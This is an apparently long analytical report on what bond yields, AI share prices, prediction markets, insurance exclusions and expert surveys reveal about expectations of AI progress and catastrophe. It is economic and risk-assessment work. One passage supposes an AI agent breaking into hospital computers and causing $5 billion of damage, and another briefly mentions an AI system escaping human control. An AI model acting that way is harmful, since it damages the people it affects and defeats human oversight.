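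The 30 dates provide fewer than 30 independent observations because some of the windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so their windows cover almost the same trading days and almost the same change in forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi's regression divides the movement on shared days among the releases, but windows that overlap this much provide little information about each release's separate effect.

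### From yields to growth or catastrophe

These results contradict the simplest version of the argument about AI and interest rates. If faster AI progress makes people expect a boom or extinction, real yields should rise after impressive releases.

To interpret the fall, Andrews and Farboodi used TIPS to calculate the real interest rate on loans that begin ten years from now. Around a release, this rate fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. In the interest-rate formula, a fall can come from slower expected growth, a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or more uncertainty. Uncertainty about long-run growth compounds, so it should lower rates most on loans that begin furthest in the future. Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern, so they set uncertainty aside as an explanation.

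That leaves two explanations. If the whole fall reflects a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money no longer matters), that chance fell by 0.098 points per release. If it reflects lower expected consumption growth, the size of the drop in growth depends on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Andrews and Farboodi assume a γ of 2, which implies that expected yearly growth fell by half of 0.098, or 0.049 points. With a γ of 0.5, the value that Chow and colleagues' survey data suggest, it would have fallen by 0.196 points.

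Adding up the 30 releases gives totals that are hard to believe. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. Since a probability can't go below zero, investors in 2022 would have had to put that chance at at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% per decade. The releases that brought forecast dates for AI closer would also have had to reassure them. Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large and the assumptions behind them implausible.

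They also have direct evidence that extreme outcomes alone don't explain the price changes. An ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction or in a world of abundance, so a change in the chance of either outcome should change both prices by the same proportion. Instead, the prices of long-dated ordinary bonds rose relative to TIPS, as they would if investors also expected less inflation.

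### Why good news might lower yields

Other economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors become more optimistic about growth. In Maresca's model, for example, the gains go to people who hold risky assets, while the savers who buy safe bonds expect to consume less.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that growth makes government debt safer because taxes rise with the economy while much public spending doesn't. In the official US projections they cite, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points (a later passage in the same post puts the fall in yields at 101). They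 found that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 AI model releases. By that calculation, the fall implies about 0.01 points of extra growth per release. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a similar fall in yields implies slower growth.

If investors had come to see the government as a safer borrower, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Kung, Lustig and Paron warn that Congress might give the extra revenue away, as it did when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

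In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, an AI boom raises the value of assets that rich households own, and these households save a larger share of their gains than other households do. The additional saving lowers interest rates, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI. On this account, most people could become better off while yields fall. But if new AI models lower yields by making shareholders richer, share prices should rise around the models' release. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual in either the S&P 500 index or Nvidia's shares, though share prices are noisy, so this is only weak evidence against Caballero's explanation.

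None of these explanations accounts for the 13 releases after which forecasters expected AI to arrive later, because yields should have risen after those releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that they weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence by 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the supposedly disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the others. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023. The forecast then stayed above 95%, so it had little room to rise.

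### Open models and shorter windows

The companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through those companies. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and studied 24 closed and 23 open releases. Fifteen trading days after a release, the 30-year yield was 13 to 18 basis points below the general trend for closed models and 11 to 15 basis points above it for open ones. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

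Björkegren suggests several possible reasons. Open models may lead many firms to borrow and build their own computing systems, or investors may expect the gains to spread more widely. He found no sign that the difference was due to a model's quality, its distance from the best model available, or (among open models) whether a Chinese company had made it. It also didn't matter whether Metaculus forecasts had moved to earlier or later dates, the distinction that made Andrews and Farboodi's result clearer. With fewer than fifty releases and many ways to divide them, some divisions will look meaningful by chance. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, both known for open models, yields still fell around the releases that moved forecasts to earlier dates, though the result was statistically weaker.

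Christensen and Rudebusch were trying to explain why the neutral rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks faded, had risen by about one percentage point since its low in 2020 or 2021. They used windows of only three days, because traders with money at stake should react quickly and less unrelated news arrives in three days than in 61. Across 26 AI release dates up to September 2025, each of their four estimates of the neutral rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, so AI news as they measure it didn't cause the rise.

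Bond yields fell by more than the neutral rate, with the ten-year Treasury yield down about 99 basis points in total. Part of this decline came from a smaller premium for holding long bonds, which fits Kung, Lustig and Paron's account. The fall in the neutral rate doesn't fit their account, because they assume that real rates rise with growth.

| Study | Releases | Window | Average change per release |
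|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 dates, closed models | 61 trading days | More than 10 basis points lower at some maturities |
| Björkegren | 24 closed models | 31 trading days | 30-year yield 13 to 18 basis points lower |
| Björkegren | 23 open models | 31 trading days | 30-year yield 11 to 15 basis points higher |
| Christensen and Rudebusch | 26 dates, closed models | 3 days | Ten-year yield about 4 basis points lower |

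The studies all find that yields fell around closed releases, but they use mostly the same dates, so their results aren't independent confirmation. The AI pattern has also lasted only three years, and Christensen and Rudebusch show that a longer one can break down. From 1989 to 2021, most of the decline in Treasury yields took place in three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings. After 2020, yields kept falling in those windows but rose strongly overall.

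### The sell-off of November 2026

The largest recent fall in AI shares followed the midterm elections rather than a model release. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and investors feared that the new majority would help opponents of data centres slow construction. In Texas, a major market for data centres, the incoming governor had campaigned on a pause. On Wednesday 4 November, shares in some companies that build data centres or supply their power equipment fell by 20% or more while the S&P 500 rose, according to finanzen.at's *The AI Selloff Is Getting Worse*.

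The selling spread on Thursday, when the S&P 500 fell by 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an index of semiconductor companies was at one point down 11.2% and Nvidia was down 9%. The Nasdaq 100 companies were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for the smaller companies to raise money.

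Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used the week of the sell-off to test whether borrowing by AI companies had pushed up long-term interest rates. If it had, the prospect of less construction should have lowered them, but the yield on a ten-year loan starting in ten years didn't fall. Brooks concludes that government deficits, not AI, explain why long yields are high. He also notes that the two-year yield rose five basis points on Friday when a strong employment report came out. He thinks it would have risen less if traders believed American growth depended on AI.

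This is weak evidence, because Brooks has only one event and the expected effect is small. Suppose AI borrowing had added 30 basis points to long yields and the election removed 30% of that increase. Yields should then fall by 9 basis points, but the random daily moves assumed earlier add up to about 13 in a week. Other news may also have affected yields that week. With the outcome of the war with Iran still uncertain, oil fell by nearly 9% on Wednesday and recovered much of the loss on Thursday, according to the CBS News article *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*. The election itself may have changed expectations about taxes and spending, which is why Christensen and Rudebusch include past election results in their list of fiscal news. If investors expected larger deficits, the resulting rise in yields could have hidden a fall due to AI.

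### Profits and public harm

During the sell-off, investors were pricing in the loss of future business. Amazon and other large cloud companies held up on the first day because slower construction might reduce their spending, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. The sell-off wiped out a great deal of shareholders' wealth, even though someone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous might think a slower build-out makes the world safer. The shuttle contractors' shares had also followed revenue. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a second study of the Challenger accident, found damage to share prices only at firms that earned more than 5% of their revenue from NASA.

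Share-price reactions to an AI accident or a pause in training also need cautious reading, because they reflect the effect on shareholders rather than on the public. Suppose an AI agent breaks into hospital computers and does $5 billion of damage. If a court makes the developer pay for all of it, the developer's market value should fall by about $5 billion. If the developer pays nothing and keeps its customers, its value may not change, though the hospitals have lost just as much. A pause in training lowers the share price by delaying revenue, but any benefit to public safety goes to people who may own no shares. If the developer is privately held, outsiders can observe only the share prices of its suppliers, partners and competitors, and a competitor's shares may rise on the same news.

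Share prices don't reflect damage from an accident beyond what the company is worth, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company is worth $1 trillion and must pay for all the damage it causes, an accident that costs $1 trillion and one that costs $50 trillion both reduce its shares to zero.

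## Prediction markets and insurance contracts

Shares and bonds reflect AI risk only through profits, saving and borrowing, but people can also trade a risk directly. In a prediction market, they buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. An insurer collects a premium and pays out if its customer suffers a stated loss. Both kinds of contract put a price on one specified event, so interpreting them takes less guesswork than interpreting a bond yield.

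### How bets become a probability

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if a ceasefire holds until June. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 45% buys the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the ceasefire fails, and this pushes the first contract's price down. The price settles where traders want equal numbers of the two contracts.

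That price depends on how much each person stakes. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews two results. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed that, under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by their money. If traders with $900 between them believe 5% and traders with $100 believe 55%, the price is 10 cents. Charles Manski assumed instead that everyone has the same budget and stakes all of it on whichever side looks profitable. A price of 10 cents then means only that a tenth of the traders put the chance above 10%, and the average belief of all traders could be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

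Prices forecast well when some traders notice mistakes and have the money and motive to correct them. According to Maresca, studies of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange known for its election contracts, found that accuracy often depended on a few such traders. They may leave mistakes uncorrected when little money is at stake. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi beat poll-based models in national, state and Senate races but was less accurate in individual House districts, where its markets ran for only six days and attracted little money.

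### Accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi's main rival is Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared 353 million trades on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025, with the outcomes. For each type of contract, Le estimated a number b. The true odds equal the price-implied odds raised to the power b, apart from a separate correction for overall bias. Prices match frequencies when b is 1 and are too close to 50% when b is above 1.

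For political contracts on Kalshi with about a week to run, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, and raising those odds to the power 1.83 gives 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. The same distortion makes low prices overstate the probability of unlikely events. The table shows what a price of 10 cents implies under Le's estimates for Kalshi trades made more than a month before the outcome.

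| Subject of the contract | b | Chance implied by a 10-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sports | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 10.8% |

These corrections are rough, since Le estimates that about half of the variation in b between types of trade is noise. Le also found that in Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The larger bets were therefore made at less accurate prices, which is some evidence against the idea that large bets improve accuracy. The pattern was not reliable on Polymarket.

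A more serious gap for disasters is that Le excluded trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, because a one-cent change at those prices affects the calculation too much. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a 2-cent contract on a rare event is overpriced or underpriced. Le also has no category for technology, and the "more than a month" category groups five weeks with five years.

### The long wait for a payout

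Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in the next 14 years, but the contract trades at 10 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 90 cents. She will get back 99 cents on average, a gain of 10%, but over 14 years that is only about 0.7% a year. In November 2026 she could earn about 5% a year on ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds, so she has no reason to correct the price, and it stays too high.

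The next table shows how high the "yes" price would have to rise before betting against the event paid better than a 5% bond. The last column assumes that the exchange pays 3.5% a year on the value of her contracts, that their price stays the same until the end, and that she reinvests the interest at the same rate.

| Years until payout | "Yes" price needed, no interest | "Yes" price needed, 3.5% interest |
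|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 3 | 14 cents | 6 cents |
| 5 | 22 cents | 9 cents |
| 14 | 50 cents | 27 cents |

She wouldn't buy "yes" on the 14-year contract either unless it cost less than about half a cent. Without interest payments, she therefore wouldn't trade at any price between half a cent and 50 cents, even though she knows the right answer.

At a price of 10 cents, a bet against an event ties up nine times as much money as a bet on it, so waiting for the contract to settle costs the sceptic more. Maresca credits this point to the economist Werner Antweiler, who showed that it pushes the prices of distant contracts towards 50%. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that pattern in more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an earlier exchange, where distant contracts were mispriced by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points. Maresca warns that such data can be misleading, because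 traders also know less about distant events.

Exchanges have responded by paying interest. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year in October 2024. By November 2026 it was paying a variable 3.5% on cash and open positions to American customers with an average balance of at least $250. Interactive Brokers pays 3.13% on the market value of its forecast contracts. In March 2026 Polymarket paid 4%, but only on a list of markets that covered elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and not AI.

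At Kalshi's rate, the expected return on the 90-cent bet rises from 0.7% to about 3.9% a year. A ten-year bond still pays more and carries no risk of losing the whole stake. The trader also cannot rely on the interest, because it is proportional to the current value of her contracts and Kalshi can change the rate at any time.

Maresca tested the effect of paying interest by having AI language models trade in simulated markets where he knew the true probabilities. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years cut the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 75% to 17%, but increased the pricing error by only 0.7 percentage points. Paying interest raised participation back to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. He concludes that earlier researchers may have overstated the problem. The result is encouraging for contracts of a year or two, but it does not cover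 waits of a decade, and it is weaker evidence about human traders because language models tend to trade more rationally than people do.

Some real contracts run much longer. A copy of Kalshi's April 2026 listings on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes a contract that pays if Elon Musk visits Mars before August 2099 or his death, whichever comes first. "Yes" was trading at about 11 cents. Anyone who thought that far too high had to pay 90 cents for "no" and might have to wait decades for a $1 payout.

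### What the AI contracts pay for

Monthly trading on prediction markets had reached billions of dollars by January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, but sport made up 81% of it on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. AI markets are far smaller, and the busier ones concern business. Orrery's *AI prediction markets* shows that about $307,000 was traded on one day in April 2026 on whether OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of the month. In November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed a total of $319,365 in trades on what Anthropic would be worth when it sold shares to the public.

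Even there, prices are imprecise. Polymarket displayed a 7% chance that Anthropic's value would fall between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A contract paying $1 if this happened cost 11.1 cents, and the opposite contract cost 96.8 cents. Traders who thought the true chance was between 3.2% and 11.1% could not expect to profit from either bet, so they would not have moved the price.

The meaning of a contract on the arrival of powerful AI depends heavily on its wording. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of a Kalshi market, gave a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source that settles the question. The company could build AGI without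 announcing it, or announce it when most researchers dispute the claim. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* showed a similar Polymarket contract at 16% for an announcement before 2027, so traders on the two exchanges roughly agreed on the chance of an announcement by then.

Kalshi's contract on an AI safety pause has the same weakness. Its terms require xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind to have paused development or training of any model, or "any other AI research, for safety reasons". Read literally, the terms would pay as much for a short pause in one minor project as for a halt to all advanced training. A February 2026 copy of the market page on Longterm Wiki shows a volume of only about $27,000 and a comment from a user who found the question "so weird" because companies routinely pause work over safety concerns. Traders have to guess both what the companies will do and how the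 exchange will interpret the rule.

News reports often leave out the contract's wording. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) gave the figure without defining "bubble" or "bursting". Less than four weeks later, AI shares had their worst sell-off in months, and a reader couldn't have told from the report whether the contract would pay out.

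None of these contracts pays out on harm to the public. An exchange could write one on, for example, an accident that kills at least 1,000 people. But nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so "yes" would be worth nothing and "no" would trade at nearly a dollar, however likely people thought extinction was.

### Betting on the end of the world

Two people can get round this by having the optimist pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as having survived if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would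 still owe the money after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone.

If the world survives, Yudkowsky will have borrowed $100 for 13 years and repaid an inflation-adjusted $200, which is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Caplan calls the arrangement mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, since at higher rates he could have doubled his money elsewhere.

The probability of extinction at which the bet breaks even depends on the interest rates available to the two bettors. If both can lend or borrow at 1% after inflation, $100 grows to $114 over 13 years. Yudkowsky expects to repay less than that only if he puts the chance of extinction above 43%. But if he would otherwise have to borrow at 5.5%, even the smallest chance makes the bet worthwhile. His acceptance therefore doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was, and with $100 at stake he may have had other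 motives. According to the terms, he hoped to keep the world from ending by exploiting Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets.

Errors in the assumed interest rate obscure small probabilities, as they do with bond yields. A 1% risk of extinction would raise the repayment a lender asks for from $114 to only $115, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the rate would change the repayment by more than that.

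*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years requires a real return of at least 19% a year. Caplan adds that people who took AI doom seriously would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, but many of them wouldn't borrow at the rate this bet implies. If Colburn could otherwise borrow at 2% after inflation, the bet would favour him only if he put the chance of extinction before 2030 above about 46%. Someone who puts it at 20% should be very worried but should still turn down the bet.

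*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, apparently with the same man. The optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports, and expects €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 if Colbourn or any of his heirs is still alive. The optimist puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. An outsider learns very little from the terms of the bet, because both men could accept them even though their estimates may differ by a factor of a million.

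Private bets like these depend on trust, and no exchange could run them on a large scale. To be sure of repayment, an exchange would have to make the pessimist deposit the money he would owe if the world survives, and a person who must lock up $200 to receive $100 has no extra money to spend before the predicted end.

Contracts on a disaster are easier to trade if the disaster leaves survivors. The blog Strange Loop Canon describes a hypothetical bank that sells an "AI Collapse Linked Note" and an open-ended catastrophe bond for AI. Real catastrophe bonds mostly cover storms and earthquakes. Investors deposit money in advance, earn high interest, and lose the deposit if the disaster happens. The contract can refer to a wind speed or an earthquake's magnitude, but AI accidents have no such scale yet.

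### How an insurer sets a premium

An insurer prices a policy by starting with the expected loss and adding the cost of holding enough money for a bad year. Suppose 1,000 firms each independently have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. The insurer expects ten claims a year costing $100 million in total, or $100,000 per firm. It would face more than 19 claims less than once every 200 years on average, so holding another $90 million makes it fairly safe. If investors want a 10% annual return for putting that $90 million at risk, this adds $9,000 to each premium. The premium is then $109,000 before office costs and profit.

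Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for all of them at once. The expected loss is still $100,000 per firm, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion, which is $9.9 billion more than its average yearly claims. At 10%, that capital costs $990,000 per firm and raises the premium to $1.09 million. Someone who divided each premium by the $10 million of cover would infer a risk of 1.09% in the earlier case and 10.9% in this one, although the true risk is 1% in both. Few firms would pay nearly eleven times their expected loss, so the insurer would probably withdraw the cover.

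Not knowing the probability of a loss has much the same effect. If an insurer with 1,000 policies thinks the yearly chance of a loss on each is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, it should prepare for either about one claim a year or about a hundred. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the same mistake would affect every one of them.

Bankruptcy limits how much of an accident's damage a share price can reflect, and it also reduces the demand for insurance. If a firm with $100 million in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 million. They won't pay for full cover unless the law forces them to. If they buy a policy voluntarily, its price reflects damage only up to the maximum payout. With a $10 million maximum, the premium could be the same whether the worst accident would cost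 $50 million or $50 billion.

### Insurers exclude AI

Business insurance used to cover many AI losses without mentioning them. The law firm Fenwick gives the example of a cyber policy that pays for a data breach involving an AI system. Insurers call this "silent AI" and have begun to end it, sometimes by stating what they cover but more often by excluding AI.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026), it applies to policies that protect company directors from lawsuits, professionals from claims over their mistakes, and managers of benefit plans from claims of mismanagement. A broader change followed in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording used by much of the American industry, published optional exclusions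 for generative AI in general liability policies. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that can create text, images, code or other content or responses, including those now built into many ordinary office programs.

Jones Day (2026), another law firm, expects many insurers to adopt the standard exclusion wording, but notes that cyber or property insurance may still pay if, say, the failure of an AI logistics platform disrupts a supply chain. In July, Carrier Management reported that insurers were still deciding what to do. Some might cover AI for an extra premium, and customers could influence their decisions when renewing policies.

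Most of the lawsuits that worry insurers are of familiar kinds. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, lists claims that hiring software discriminates against applicants and that companies misled shareholders about their AI. Such cases could be expensive, especially if one widely used product leads to thousands of them, but they have little to do with whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Nuclear liability

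Insurers have excluded a whole technology before. Standard policies in the United States don't cover nuclear accidents. A separate group, American Nuclear Insurers, sells liability cover designed for those accidents, up to $500 million per site.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site must carry this $500 million private policy. If an accident costs the public more, operators contribute up to about $158 million for each large power reactor in the country (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total cover at more than $16 billion and says that the cap on liability encouraged private investment in nuclear power. Victims bear any losses above that total unless Congress decides to compensate them with taxpayers' money.

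This arrangement solves much of the bankruptcy problem, because one reactor's owner can draw on money from the whole industry. It also gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other reactors. But it produces almost no information about severe accidents. The premium for the first layer reflects damage only up to $500 million, and owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so nobody sets a price for it in advance.

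Insurance prices can't establish the probability needed to value the public's share of the risk, so it has to come from another source, such as the fault trees engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident. Suppose a severe accident would cost $100 billion, about $84 billion more than the system can pay. If the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the expected uncovered loss is $840,000 a year per reactor. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises to $84 million.

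### What a refusal to insure reveals

High risk alone is a poor explanation for the AI exclusions, although people sometimes treat them as proof that insurers consider AI too dangerous to cover. If insurers knew that each year a fifth of their customers would lose $1 million, independently of one another, they could quote each customer an annual premium of a little over $200,000, though customers might refuse to pay it.

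Insurers' ignorance of the risk better explains the timing of the exclusions. The new wording arrived while courts were still deciding who is liable for what AI systems do, and Verisk describes the subject as an "emerging exposure". Insurers can exclude the risk from policies they priced without it, then sell cover for it separately once they have some claims to study. Their motive is commercial as well as cautious. If this is the main reason for the exclusions, they should narrow as claims accumulate.

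Correlated losses could keep these exclusions in place for much longer. Nuclear power has decades of operating experience, yet the nuclear exclusion survives alongside a policy with a firm maximum payout. Insurers evidently will cover reactors up to a limit, but they avoid the rare accident that would bring huge claims at once. The equivalent in AI would be policies that cover a single customer's losses but limit the total payout for failures of any one model.

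The terms of future AI policies should therefore be more informative than the exclusions. A fall in the price of small policies would suggest that everyday AI claims are rarer or cheaper than insurers feared. A strict limit on simultaneous claims would show that insurers still worry about one failure affecting many policyholders at once.

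## Expert surveys and structured elicitation

When no trader or insurer will price a disaster, people who need a probability usually ask experts for one. In a survey, the organiser sends many people the same questions and reports their answers. Respondents may spend only a few seconds on each question, may interpret the wording differently, and don't see one another's answers. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities from experts. The organiser usually works with a smaller panel, trains its members to state probabilities, gives them the same evidence, questions their reasoning and shows them one another's answers. She then combines their revised probabilities using a rule chosen in advance. These steps should clear up misunderstandings, so that any remaining disagreement is about the risk itself.

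### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe the method in *Scalable Delphi*. Experts read a briefing and independently give probabilities with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the figures and arguments, including the reasons for unusual answers, and the experts then revise their estimates. The summary and revision steps are repeated until the answers settle. A three-round study typically takes three or four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

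Anonymity makes it easier for experts to abandon a bad argument and harder for them to prevail by reputation. But they may also move towards the group because they dislike being the outlier. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that, in one two-round study of ransomware, a measure of disagreement within the human panel fell by a quarter after its members saw one another's answers. The members may have learned something or merely conformed. If nine people say 2% and a tenth says 30% because she knows of a flaw the others have missed, the panel's estimate gets worse if she gives in.

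The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates with group discussion. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees the anonymous answers and discusses them with a facilitator, who asks for opposing evidence and checks that everyone understands the question in the same way. Afterwards each expert privately makes a new estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organiser aggregates these estimates, usually by averaging. Discussion can quickly reveal that two people mean different things by "AI accident", but a persuasive speaker can still sway the whole group towards a wrong answer.

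### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) is a typical application. Experts forecast price changes confidentially, and the final estimates gave the most weight to those who had done best on related seed questions.

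For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers: one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, one with even odds, and one with a 5% chance of being too low. These divide the possible values into four sections, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s is the share of true answers that actually fall in each section and p is the share that should, her departure from the ideal is

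D = Σ s ln(s/p)

Her statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart at least this far by chance. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates it by comparing 2N × D with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also rewards narrow ones. Informativeness is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions, where p is the probability the expert gives to each section of the plausible range and r is the share of the range that section covers. An expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy multiplied by her informativeness. If her accuracy is below a chosen threshold, she gets no weight, as *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains.

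Suppose a cautious expert and a confident expert answer 20 seed questions, and the plausible values for each run from 0 to 100.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical three numbers | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four sections | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy × informativeness | 0.55 | 0.12 |
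| Share of the weight | 82% | 18% |

The confident expert's ranges are half as wide as the cautious expert's, but six true answers fell outside them when only two should have. Both experts then estimate the chance that a new type of system will cause more than ten accidents next year. If the cautious expert says 60% and the confident expert says 10%, the weighted answer is 51%, compared with 35% under equal weights.

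These weights depend on very few answers. With one more miss on each side, the confident expert's accuracy score would fall from 0.10 to 0.006, and an analyst using a threshold of 0.05 would ignore her. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

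Related seed questions make this worse, because an expert who misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. If the 20 questions provided only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the confident expert's accuracy score would be 0.38 and her weight 44%. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

### Do the weights improve the answer?

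Seed questions can identify some real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored higher than their students on technical questions for both accuracy and informativeness. It also reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. That test was much too easy for Cooke's weights, because the researchers judged them with the same questions and scoring formula they had used to set them.

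Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a fairer test on 33 later studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the studies on accuracy and informativeness combined. Their advantage came from being about twice as informative, since equal weights were better on accuracy alone. Someone who mainly fears an outcome outside the stated range might therefore prefer equal weights.

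The weights may be most useful as protection against bad panellists. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tests them on panels of language models. Simple averaging did well when every model was strong but became fragile when the panel included unreliable ones.

Even the fairer test doesn't show that seed questions resemble the target question, because the held-out questions came from the same list. Food prices are a favourable case, since estimating past and future prices takes much the same knowledge. For AI, an organiser might ask about last year's test scores or the number of reported incidents. An expert who follows these closely would get a high weight, but she may be no better than her colleagues at judging whether an AI system could escape human control.

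### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers do not use seed questions or give respondents feedback. AI Impacts, a research group, has run four since 2016, all led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that nearly all the questions were the same as in earlier years, so the answers can show a trend.

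One question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Another is when every occupation could be fully automated. The table gives the year when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

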